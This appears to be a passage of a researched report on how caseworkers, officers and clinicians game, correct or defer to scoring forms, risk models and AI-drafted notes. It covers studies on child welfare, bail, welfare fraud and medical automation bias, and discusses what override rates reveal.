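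Adding questions might make a form harder to manipulate, because each answer then matters less. Banerjee and colleagues suspect this is one reason people didn't stop buying televisions. Indonesia's formula uses 34 kinds of housing features and possessions, whereas Britain once taxed houses by their windows, and owners boarded them up. But a longer form is also harder to check. An early version of the Kenyan paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites a finding by Niehaus and colleagues that extra poverty indicators can make targeting worse if the officials who apply them are corrupt. So a long form may work well against applicants who are guessing the weights, but badly against an assessor who knows them and can stretch several answers a little.

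The value of a second assessment depends on the second assessor's information and independence. The Swiss credit officers' corrections added no detectable information about who would default, perhaps because the officers hadn't met the clients. In Murrie's experiment, experts leaned towards the side they thought had hired them, so if a care provider pays both assessors, they may agree with each other and both be wrong. The agency would do better to choose the second assessor at random, hide the first set of answers from them and arrange a new visit, but this roughly doubles the cost of each case it checks.

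Logging is much cheaper, but it worked unusually well at the European bank because officers generally didn't know about the archive. Once assessors know that someone reads the log, they can work out the score on paper and enter only their final answers. The log may still deter those who would have tried out different answers on the screen. An agency can make it more useful by withholding the score until the assessor submits the answers, then requiring a reason for any later change.

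Many companies retrain their model when people learn to exploit it. In the 2023 simulations, this came close to the robust method after about four rounds of adaptation and retraining, but then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than never retraining at all. Each retraining fitted the new rule to behaviour that people had adopted under the previous rule and dropped once the weights changed.

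The robust method avoids this cycle but needs good estimates of what people will do. As a cheaper alternative to an experiment, the researchers asked 171 people, including academics and local staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The correlation between the predicted and measured difficulty of changing each behaviour was only 0.30. In simulations, a rule based on these predictions was substantially more accurate than the standard rule for one trait and about as accurate for the other.

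### Should the weights be public?

If the weights are public, an applicant who scored 28 on the council's form, two points short, can see that one more point on the meals question would have brought an approval, and ask her daughter to write a letter about the fire. Without the weights, she has to dispute every answer or guess which one matters. But an assessor can also use the weights to pick an answer to change before submitting the form.

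Solid evidence supports keeping scoring rules secret. SISBEN scores began to cluster below the cut-off after the government explained the formula to local officials. In Kenya, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when participants could see the rule, but only 39% did when they couldn't. For example, people who wanted the app to classify them as high earners appeared to send more texts when the rule rewarded fewer, though that estimate is imprecise.

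But those participants had little chance to learn, because the researchers never gave them a secret challenge about a trait whose formula they had already seen. People with more time and more at stake can do better. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, worked out its rule and took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy may therefore hide the weights better from applicants, who need them to contest a decision, than from assessors, who see many results.

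Secrecy can also cause distortion. Indonesian households stopped reporting televisions that the formula didn't count. This didn't affect their eligibility, but it made the national survey less accurate. And if only some people discover a secret rule, the rule-setter can't correct for their higher scores without penalising everyone else.

Publishing a rule that people can easily exploit therefore does real harm, though the Kenyan experiment suggests a rule-setter can reduce that harm by over half with better weights. Whether the remaining harm is worth accepting depends on how many wrong decisions people would get corrected if they knew the weights, which none of the four experiments measured. An agency could find out by sending a full breakdown of the score to a random half of the applicants it refuses and having neutral assessors re-examine disputed cases. This matters beyond Kenya because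 Australia's Ombudsman has called for disclosure in home care and DWP already publishes the points for PIP.

Some of the conflict is also avoidable, because the applicant needs the weights after the decision, while an assessor who wants to steer the result needs them before submitting the form. An agency could send every applicant the weights with the result and still keep the running total off the assessor's screen. Hiding the total would achieve little on a three-question form, because the assessor could do the sum in their head. With 34 items and a complicated formula, fewer assessors would work it out, though a determined one could put the published weights into a spreadsheet.

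## Fieldwork: how frontline workers make the form fit the case

The European bank's archive recorded every figure an officer tried, but not why the officer tried it. Researchers who observe meetings and interview staff can at least ask. Many of the workers they met said they were correcting a wrong result.

### How a needs assessment became a pay scale

For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), Saxena observed 80 team meetings at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin and interviewed 20 of its staff. The agency, a private non-profit under contract to the state, takes over cases after state investigators have found abuse or neglect. Its caseworkers have to complete the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment, which has 104 items on how a child is behaving and coping.

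CANS was designed to help the people around a child share what they knew and plan care. The state turned it into a formula that calculates which mental-health services the child should receive, which of five levels of foster home the child should live in, and how much the state pays the foster parents. Greater needs lead to more services, a higher level and more money. Caseworkers complete CANS in the child's first 30 days and then every six months, using information about the child's behaviour from the foster parents, whose payments depend on the result.

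Staff gave three reasons for inflated scores. First, good foster homes were scarce, and a child who had to move again might lose the only adults they had got to know, so caseworkers raised scores to keep families from giving up. Second, many staff thought the basic rate was too low. Third, some foster parents ran their homes like a business. A supervisor said that parents who had received $1,500 for one child would demand the same for the next, whatever that child needed, and would press the case manager to score accordingly. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise a payment without anyone noticing.

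The formula also cuts a family's pay when a child improves. Another supervisor complained that foster parents who took children to all their activities were getting half as much as others who put in no effort.

Staff sometimes changed scores to match the available placements. If the formula recommended a residential centre and no centre had a place, they altered the answers until it recommended a group home or foster family, even one that couldn't meet the child's needs. They also changed scores to prepare for an expected crisis. One consultant described a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays, which forced a foster parent to quit work to provide care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores before the illness began.

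One set of answers determines the child's level of home, therapy and payment, so changing the answers to fix one result can make the others wrong. Suppose a child needs a level 2 home and no therapy, which brings $1,000 a month, but the foster parents can't continue for less than $1,500. The caseworker can enter only needs, not a payment, so she enters the needs of a level 4 child. The family gets its $1,500, and the child gets weekly therapy for problems they don't have. Six months later, accurate answers would cut the payment again, so she repeats the false ones, which makes it look as if the child made no progress in half a year of therapy.

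Saxena and Guha found that children at the agency were going to therapy they didn't necessarily need. Policymakers had expected costs to fall as good care reduced children's needs, but the agency's data specialists described several cases in which the payment kept rising. The agency must enter its cases in the state's database but can't download them to study its own work. So the staff who know which scores are false can't analyse the data, and the state's analysts may not know about the false scores.

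We can't tell from this study how common the practice was. Saxena and Guha didn't count altered scores, and only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers. Most of the others were supervisors or consultants.

### Trying out answers before a bail hearing

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. In many places, a pretrial officer first completes a risk assessment, which produces a recommendation that the judge can ignore. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in this process. She spoke to 26 across 11 states and then concentrated on Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same form. The answers on that form add up to a score, which gives a risk level, and a table combines this level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention.

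Officers have a lot of discretion over two of the inputs, employment and history of drug abuse. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, whether or not they paid tax. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Virginia's manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse, but doesn't define how far back "the past" goes. An officer who relied on conversation pointed out that "a while" might mean two or three years to her and three days to an addict.

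Some officers used this vagueness deliberately. If a defendant was close to the line between the two recommendations, one told Riley, "I will go back and play with it and change it", to see whether a different answer on jobs or drugs would alter the result. Usually it didn't. When it did, the officer sometimes kept the more favourable answer, if it seemed legitimate. Unlike the European bank's loan officers, who earned a fee for every loan, this officer apparently used the form to find out how much the recommendation depended on a judgement that was already uncertain.

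Virginia's officers can also override a recommendation openly, by choosing a different one and writing a short justification for the court. Under state guidelines, they should do this in no more than 15% of cases. Officers can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and adding comments to argue against it, or by changing an answer so that the form gives the recommendation they prefer.

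Riley classifies these interventions by whether the rules provide for them, whether they leave a record that names the officer, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. A more generous answer about drug history leaves no record, and may not break a rule, because the manual is so loose. So a cap on overrides limits the kind of intervention that is easiest to check.

Kentucky has moved much of this work from local officers to state-run call centres, which calculate the scores using a form that doesn't require an interview. But officers in Kentucky also prepare reports on a defendant's finances, past conduct and criminal history, which they can use to persuade the judge. In a third state, a form that didn't require an interview still produced inconsistent scores, because counties interpreted the same risk factors differently.

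### When the worker knows more than the software

Nurses on a telephone helpline can influence a caller's answer by how they ask the question. NHS Direct was a 24-hour line in England and Wales where nurses used software called CAS to advise callers whether to look after themselves, contact a family doctor or go to hospital. Managers wanted the software to make the advice uniform. In *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise*, Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues (2005) found that nurses used it in different ways, put their own expertise first and gave callers an individual service.

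A nurse can make the form fit the case without entering anything false. Asking "You're not short of breath, are you?" will probably get more noes than asking "How is your breathing?", and the nurse can honestly record the answer to either question. Checking the entries against the caller's words would reveal nothing wrong.

Greatbatch and colleagues expected the attempt at standardisation to have limited success, partly because of how nurses understand their profession and partly because a rule-based system captures only some of what experts do. Nicholls (2012), in *Do Algorithms Provide Consistency in Clinical Cue Acquisition in Telephone Consultation*, notes that several studies had found significant variation between nurses who used such software. Variation alone doesn't show whether the nurses improved the advice. Some of it may have come from nurses who noticed something the software's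 questions didn't cover, and some from nurses who were more cautious than others.

Raso's *Displacement as Regulation* (2017) describes how welfare caseworkers in Ontario worked around the program that calculated benefits. One way was to adjust what they entered so that clients would get what the caseworkers believed the law allowed. If a program misapplies the law, an inaccurate entry can produce the legally correct payment. But the caseworker may also have misread the law, and someone who looks only at the payment can't tell.

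### Why they did it

| Motive | Example | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a client | A caseworker raises a child's scores so that the foster family can afford to continue | A child who is sent to unnecessary therapy |
| Protecting oneself | A pretrial officer recommends jail so that nobody can blame the agency for a later crime | A defendant who would have caused no trouble |
| Saving time | Jail staff report that a defendant refused an interview | A defendant who goes to court without a score |
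| Gaining money | Foster parents exaggerate a child's behaviour | The state, and foster parents who report honestly |
| Correcting a rule | A consultant raises scores before a predictable crisis | Anyone who later relies on the data |

Fear of blame was common among the pretrial officers. One said that in a rape case they would recommend against release even if the form favoured it, and would rather "let the judge override me". Another did the same for people accused of sexual offences against children, because of how a release would look. These officers disagreed with the recommendation rather than entering false information, but the same fear could also influence how an officer fills in the form. After prosecutors had made officers feel personally responsible for recommendations they hadn't chosen, one agency put a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation came from a computer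 and not from its staff.

Officers may also try to protect a client by keeping them in jail. One officer told Riley that a homeless daily heroin user with no family would end up "right back here or dead" if released. Virginia's form predicts the risk to the public and to the court process, but this officer was trying to prevent an overdose. Riley points out that another officer with the same worry might recommend release with drug counselling.

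The desire to save time can distort scores too. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study of CANS by Lyons and colleagues, which found that clinical therapists detected more mental-health needs than caseworkers did. The therapists had better training, but they earned money by treating the needs they found, while caseworkers had to find a service and book the appointments for any need they recorded. In Virginia, pretrial officers suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined an interview, to avoid arranging one. Judges sometimes took a missing score as a sign that the defendant hadn't cooperated.

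We should be careful with these explanations, because people tend to describe their own motives more kindly than other people's. The caseworkers said that foster parents exaggerated for money, but Saxena and Guha didn't interview any foster parents. Pretrial officers blamed jail staff for the missing interviews, but Riley doesn't appear to have interviewed any jail staff. A caseworker who raises a score to keep a child in the same home may sincerely want to spare the child another move, but she also avoids having to find a new family.

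### One caseworker, two records

Caseworkers often write notes about a family as well as filling in a form, so researchers can compare the two. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) does this with existing data on 2,000 child-protection cases in Washington State. The form was the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), on which caseworkers rate risks from 0 to 5. More than 30 states have adopted it. An earlier research team had converted the notes into numbers.

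| Topic | Notes described a risk, form had "no risk" | Notes described no risk, form had moderate or higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | – |
| Lack of basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The first column is a share of the cases where the notes described a risk, and the second is a share of the cases where they described none. So in nearly a third of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, a model that used only the form would not detect that risk.

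The same caseworker produced both records and either could be right, so these aren't error rates for WARM. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a child who has suffered sexual abuse but whose main carer is now protecting them. The caseworker might rate the abuse as high risk on the form but note no continuing danger in the case notes. The records could also differ because the caseworker wrote the notes later or the researchers who coded them misunderstood. The study doesn't show that anyone distorted a rating on purpose.

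The WARM form depends heavily on the caseworker's impression of the parents. Saxena and colleagues built a statistical model to find which ratings best predicted whether a case counted as one of continuing risk. The main carer's stress and cooperation with the agency were among the strongest predictors. A rating one step worse on cooperation went with about 50% higher odds of continuing risk. A parent might seem uncooperative because they are hiding something or because the caseworker treated them badly, but the rating is the same in both cases. Developers have since reused WARM's ratings in more complex prediction models, usually without the notes that might explain them.

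### From a caseworker's comment to a fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model that drew on caseworkers' impressions of clients to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the benefit rules, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code, as well as training data that the city had disclosed by accident.

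The model used 315 inputs. Many were facts such as age, but others were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a client's appearance. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) mentions a rating of how well someone copes with pressure and setbacks. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) gives the example of a caseworker who records signs of low self-esteem. The caseworker may see this as a vulnerability, but the entry could lead the model to rate the client as more suspicious.

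A caseworker would have found it almost impossible to predict the effect of such a comment. The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people into groups using up to nine questions, such as whether someone was under 30 and then whether they had lived at their address for more than 100 days, and gave each group a value. The model added up the values from all the trees and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. Because each question could depend on earlier answers, the same comment might have raised one client's score and lowered another's.

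Even an empty field could affect a client's fraud score. Lighthouse Reports found that clients with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment under headings such as "attitude". The reporters tested the effect by changing selected inputs in copies of the real records and running them through the model. The missing comments slightly raised the score for an invented profile of a young migrant worker. A caseworker may have left the field blank because the conversation was difficult, without knowing that a fraud model would use the blank.

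The Wisconsin caseworkers knew that recording greater needs would bring more money, so they could steer the payment. Rotterdam's caseworkers also supplied inputs, but an opinion they wrote to help someone find work could contribute to an investigation they neither wanted nor expected. They influenced the result without any real authority over it, and a caseworker who wanted to protect a client from suspicion wouldn't have known what to write.

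The model had bigger problems than the opinions. Age was by far its most important input. On a scale where age scores 100, a record of psychological problems that prevented work scores only 7.3, according to van Schie and colleagues. People under 27 made up almost 7% of recipients but only 0.4% of the training data, or 52 people, so the model had very little basis for judging them. The city found that the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, as Rotterdam's did, the model would find one in about 32%, and two in three investigations would find none. The training data also counted honest mistakes as breaches.

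Lighthouse Reports couldn't check whether the model was less accurate for some groups than for others, because the city withheld the results of individual investigations. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned that using low literacy as a stand-in for other traits could bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city executive accepted all six recommendations. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after the city's own tests found bias that it couldn't remove.

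### Does changing an answer count as oversight?

A program director at the Wisconsin agency denied that staff were gaming CANS. She regarded CANS as policy, and said policy always has gaps and contradictions: "we interpret it and bend it however necessary to make it work". Saxena and Guha partly agree. They use the word "gamification" but prefer "repair work", meaning the extra labour needed to make a flawed system function.

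A worker who raises a score they believe is accurate is still gaming the system, so the director's argument is better read as saying that the gaming is justified, and in some cases it probably is. Staff told Saxena and Guha that they had to follow the placement CANS recommended. If a worker can't override a bad result, changing an input may be the only way to prevent it in time. The caseworker has met the child, knows that the winter crisis is coming and can act before the family gives up.

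But whether a child benefits depends on who the caseworker is. Most case managers at the agency leave within two years, and newcomers have to learn from colleagues how to raise a score safely. A child with a new or scrupulous caseworker may therefore lose a placement that a more practised colleague would have saved. Foster parents who push hard may get more than those who don't complain. No record is kept of these favours, so neither the child nor a quieter foster family can appeal against one that someone else received.

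Quiet corrections also hide the fault from the rule-setter. Suppose the payment is too low in 100 placements, and caseworkers inflate the scores in 80 of them. The state loses only 20 families, and its records show 80 more children with severe needs. It may well conclude that it should pay for more therapy rather than raise the basic rate. The state would be much more likely to find the mistake if caseworkers had instead written 100 overrides that gave the low rate as the reason.

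Changing inputs is a poor form of oversight, even when it helps someone, because it adds a second unchecked decision to the first. For proper oversight, an agency would have to let workers replace the result openly, keep their original answers and have someone else read their reasons. If many workers override the same result, the agency should examine the rule before it questions the workers. Virginia has some of these measures, but officers there still change answers, so allowing open overrides wouldn't end the practice. An open override isn't always a correction either, as the officers who feared blame for a release show.

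An agency can also keep an assessment separate from payments. The Wisconsin agency built a second tool, 7ei, which tracks how a case develops in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the carer's capacity. The team discusses the case, and one trained member scores it. The agency links the scores to the team's notes, and a decline in one area prompts a consultation. Saxena and Guha found that staff engaged with 7ei much more willingly than with CANS. But 7ei required extensive training and regular meetings, and the evidence that it helped families comes mainly from the staff's own accounts.

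## Complacency: do people check what they enter and what comes back?

The Wisconsin caseworkers who raised a child's scores had looked at the answers they changed, but many wrong answers stay in a file because nobody looks at them. People can fail to check a form or note that arrives partly filled in, and they can fail to check the result the computer returns. We need separate evidence for each, since a nurse who checks every entry may still accept whatever score comes back.

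### Answers that are already there

Many forms open with an answer already filled in, such as last year's rating or a preset "no", and an assessor can keep it by doing nothing. Suppose the council's form shows last year's answer on meals, and the correct answer has changed for 10 in every 100 clients. If assessors ask about meals on only half their visits, they miss about 5 of the 10 changes. About 95% of the answers are then correct, although half went unchecked. A supervisor who samples them will find few errors, and the assessors will learn that the old answer is usually right.

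Hospital notes also contain a lot of old text. Wang and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians at a San Francisco hospital had typed only 18% of the text in a typical progress note. They had copied 46%, and software had imported the rest. Copying is often sensible, because a patient's allergies rarely change. But Sorin and Klang point out in *AI Scribe Safety* (2026) that the next medication list may repeat a wrong dose, and that referrals, billing codes and other AI tools may rely on the same note. A doctor who later finds the dose in three places may take the repetition as confirmation, even though all three entries come from one mistake.

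### Notes that an AI has drafted

AI scribes draft the notes of a consultation and leave the doctor to correct and sign them. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial products on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted. AI reviewers proposed thousands of possible errors, and two other AI models then tried to refute the important ones. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that survived this check. Some notes described a physical examination when the consultation was a telephone call. The share of faulty notes ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict a standard the audit applied, so an error rate means little without knowing what was counted as an error.

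Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, looked at errors and editing. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of the drafts with a short survey. Of the reviewed drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained something nobody had said, and 9.3% misused something somebody had said. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the doctor thought an error could cause serious harm if it stayed in. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

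The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Doctors left 14.9% of the notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words, with individual doctors' averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The 14.9% isn't a reliable measure of complacency. Of the reviewed drafts, 68% had no problem worth rating, so the doctors could have read every unedited note carefully and found nothing to change. A doctor who rewrites half a note for style may also leave a wrong dose in it. Taylor and colleagues didn't match the edits to the errors, so we can't tell how many errors the doctors corrected.

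Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Twenty primary care doctors each handled 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with each error, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. That is about 7 to 9 doctors per draft, so several others must have edited the draft but left the error in. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

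These doctors were answering invented patients. A doctor who signs a note after a real consultation may remember what the patient said, so the miss rate for notes could be lower. *For the record*, a review of the research, cites a much better result for notes made by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has dictated a note knows what it should say, which may explain part of the difference.

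In ordinary work, clinicians can also ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from audit logs that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the message drafts. Clinicians may well reject the worst ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used AI to search 1,570 drafts for errors and counted 0.27 per draft in the 132 that clinicians used, against 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. A few subtle errors, such as not telling a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages out of 132, which could easily be chance.

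Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. A doctor can see a false diagnosis on the screen, but has to remember a symptom to notice that it is missing. Doctors also differ a lot in how they check. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation. 41% said they correct nearly all of it, while 16% said they correct a tenth or less.

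To measure how many of an AI scribe's errors doctors leave uncorrected, researchers would need the recording, the AI's draft and the signed note from the same real visits. They would also have to repeat the measurement as the tools improve, because doctors have less reason to look for errors when the scribe makes fewer of them.

### When the computer's advice is wrong

Psychologists studied this problem in pilots and control-room operators long before doctors had AI scribes. The standard account is *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments. People tend to miss a system's failures when it has been consistently reliable and they have other things to do. In one experiment on a simulated cockpit, participants caught about 82% of an automatic monitor's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it stayed constant.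 Parasuraman and Manzey attribute this to people shifting their attention from a system that seems to work to tasks that need them. Experts also miss failures this way, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it.

Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a computer's advice instead of weighing other evidence. It can lead to omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where someone acts on wrong advice.

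Recent trials have measured the harm this does in medicine. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Showing clinicians which part of the X-ray the model had relied on made little difference, even when that part was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

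If a hospital's model behaved like the biased one for about 20% of patients and like the ordinary one for the rest, the gains and losses would cancel out. The clinicians might not notice, because the advice would still be good most of the time.

Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced. The wrong suggestions did somewhat less harm than this drop implies, since the radiologists would presumably have scored below 80% without help.

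Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Half saw correct advice from ChatGPT on six written cases, and the other half saw wrong advice on three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. Both groups saw the same advice on the other three cases, so the gap on the cases with wrong advice was probably about twice the overall gap.

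No patient depended on the answers in these trials, and the doctors might have been more careful if one had.

### The fault in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County provided evidence from real cases. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. One model estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home, and another estimates how likely a further report is. The screen shows the highest score for any child in the case. While the fault lasted, a removal score of 18 or more also brought up a "mandatory" flag, and the worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

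Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most of the wrong scores were too low. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they could still open the correct records and had heard the caller's account.

Researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct data. This gave them a natural experiment, in which an accident varies something that researchers couldn't ethically vary themselves. They could compare referrals whose score should have been higher with others that had the same score on the screen. If the workers had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated both groups equally often.

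In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined 11,802 referrals and found that workers did not simply follow the score on the screen. When it showed a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, but around 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among the families investigated, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

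Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied 14,475 referrals and adjusted for the displayed score, the allegations and other details. Workers investigated about 12 percentage points more often when the displayed score was too low, but only about 4 points less often when it was too high. Perhaps they were more afraid of missing a child in danger than of making an unnecessary visit. Workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced were no better than newcomers at compensating for these errors, although the newcomers' decisions followed the displayed score slightly more closely.

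The mandatory flag may have been harder to resist. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66% of all flagged referrals and 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests that they recognized some of the mistakes. But a follow-up also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) found signs that workers investigated wrongly flagged families more often than similar families without a flag, and that these investigations led to services less often. With only 41 such referrals, neither difference was statistically clear. Both findings could be true if the flag influenced workers' decisions without determining them.

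The fault turned real histories into zeros, so the families whose scores were too low were often those with worrying records. This makes it hard to tell whether workers noticed that a score was wrong, because a worker who never looked at the score and simply read the records would have produced much the same pattern. The workers didn't ignore the tool completely, though. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the referrals that would have earned a mandatory flag, and afterwards 71%.

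So the results show that workers kept using other information, not that they detected a fault. The county didn't fix the fault until February 2019, two and a half years after introducing the tool. As with the quiet corrections in Wisconsin, people got many individual cases right without the rule-setter learning that anything was wrong.

### What caseworkers do with a score

Child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, agreed to let researchers film their meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses the transcripts, which cover 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see a new risk score from 1 to 20. Those teams discussed each report and reached a view before opening the score.

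Caseworkers found middling scores useless. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." They paid more attention to very high or very low scores, but these rarely changed the decision. The team didn't question a score that matched its view and usually explained away one that didn't, for example by saying that it relied too much on old records. This criticism was often fair, because the score didn't use anything from the new report. In one case, a caseworker speculated that a child injured by their mother would have scored 1 if the family had had no history.

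Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after the team saw a score. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team switched from leaving the report alone to acting on it.

The teams' checks were one-sided, although they look like the opposite of automation bias. A faulty score that matched a mistaken first impression would have gone unchallenged. The teams may also have behaved differently on camera, and the tool was so new that some staff hadn't read the training material.

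Forming a view first probably helped them resist bad scores, but it may also have made them dismiss useful ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that, in another large county in the western United States, a similar score was better than the teams' own decisions at predicting which children the authorities would later remove from home. Removal isn't a perfect test, since the teams also had to consider whether a visit would help.

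Because of a technical problem, that county's teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to estimate the score's effect. Teams that used the score investigated fewer low-risk and medium-risk families, and the number of high-risk families they investigated changed little. The effect faded over time, although teams consulted the score more often.

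This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main regressions use only 6,845 of about 130,000 observations, each pairing a child with a referral. With all adjustments, the results for low-risk and medium-risk families are only marginally significant. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, the reverse of what we'd expect if the score mainly reduced investigations. Morning sessions may already have differed from afternoon sessions before the tool arrived. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a method that compares the gap before and after the tool's introduction, but later concede that unreliable timestamps made this impossible.

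A coloured label appeared beside the score. Teams investigated cases just above the threshold for red ("very high") more often than cases just below it, which were labelled orange ("high"). The study found no effect at most other colour changes. This fits the finding from Douglas County that extreme scores get the most attention.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff interviewed each person and entered the answers to a 24-item questionnaire, and the computer chose the profile. Staff could change it, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The foundation attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

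Police in Spain use a system called VioGén when someone, usually a woman, reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, and the computer assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the police provide. The Eticas Foundation, which audited the system from outside in 2022, reported that officers kept the computer's level in about 95% of cases. At the time, they could raise the level but not lower it.

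Critics have taken both figures as evidence that the humans were only rubber stamps. They might be right, but an override rate mixes several things together:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of results that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong results that staff override, and *f* is the share of right results that they override. Suppose Polish staff never overrode a right result. An override rate of 0.58% would then mean that they caught 58% of the errors if 1% of the profiles were wrong, but only 2.9% if 20% were wrong.

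A higher override rate is no easier to interpret. The table shows three invented offices that each handle 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and override 5% of them.

| Office | Wrong results from the computer | Wrong results overridden | Right results overridden | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful staff, good rule | 60 | 48 | 2 | 14 |
| Deferential staff, bad rule | 300 | 40 | 10 | 270 |
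| Poor judgement, good rule | 60 | 5 | 45 | 100 |

Staff in the last office override the system as often as staff in the first, but their clients end up worse off than if the staff had accepted every output.

In Poland and Spain, the person who could override the result had also filled in the form. This makes real agreement more likely, because the result already reflects that person's impression of the case. An officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger will probably choose answers that lead to a high risk level, and then have no reason to raise it. But the override log can also miss disagreement. Someone who expects an unsuitable result can change an answer beforehand, as Virginia's pretrial officers did, and the log will show that they agreed with the computer.

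The override rate also depends on how much effort and risk an override involves. Suppose staff check every result and disagree with 5% of them, but have to write a justification and persuade a supervisor each time they override one. They may do this only for the worst tenth of those cases, so the override rate is 0.5%. These staff weren't complacent, but most of the results they thought wrong still took effect. Such a barrier doesn't always keep the rate low, though. Allegheny's workers also needed a supervisor's approval, and about a third of the referrals with a mandatory flag still went uninvestigated.

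### Telling agreement from deference

An agency could ask staff to record their own decision before they see the computer's. If 99% of their decisions match the computer's, a low override rate mostly reflects agreement. If 20% differ and nearly all of those staff then switch to the computer's decision, they are deferring. Deferring can be sensible when the computer uses information that staff lack. To find out who was right, the agency could have neutral assessors re-examine a random sample of the cases where the two decisions differed.

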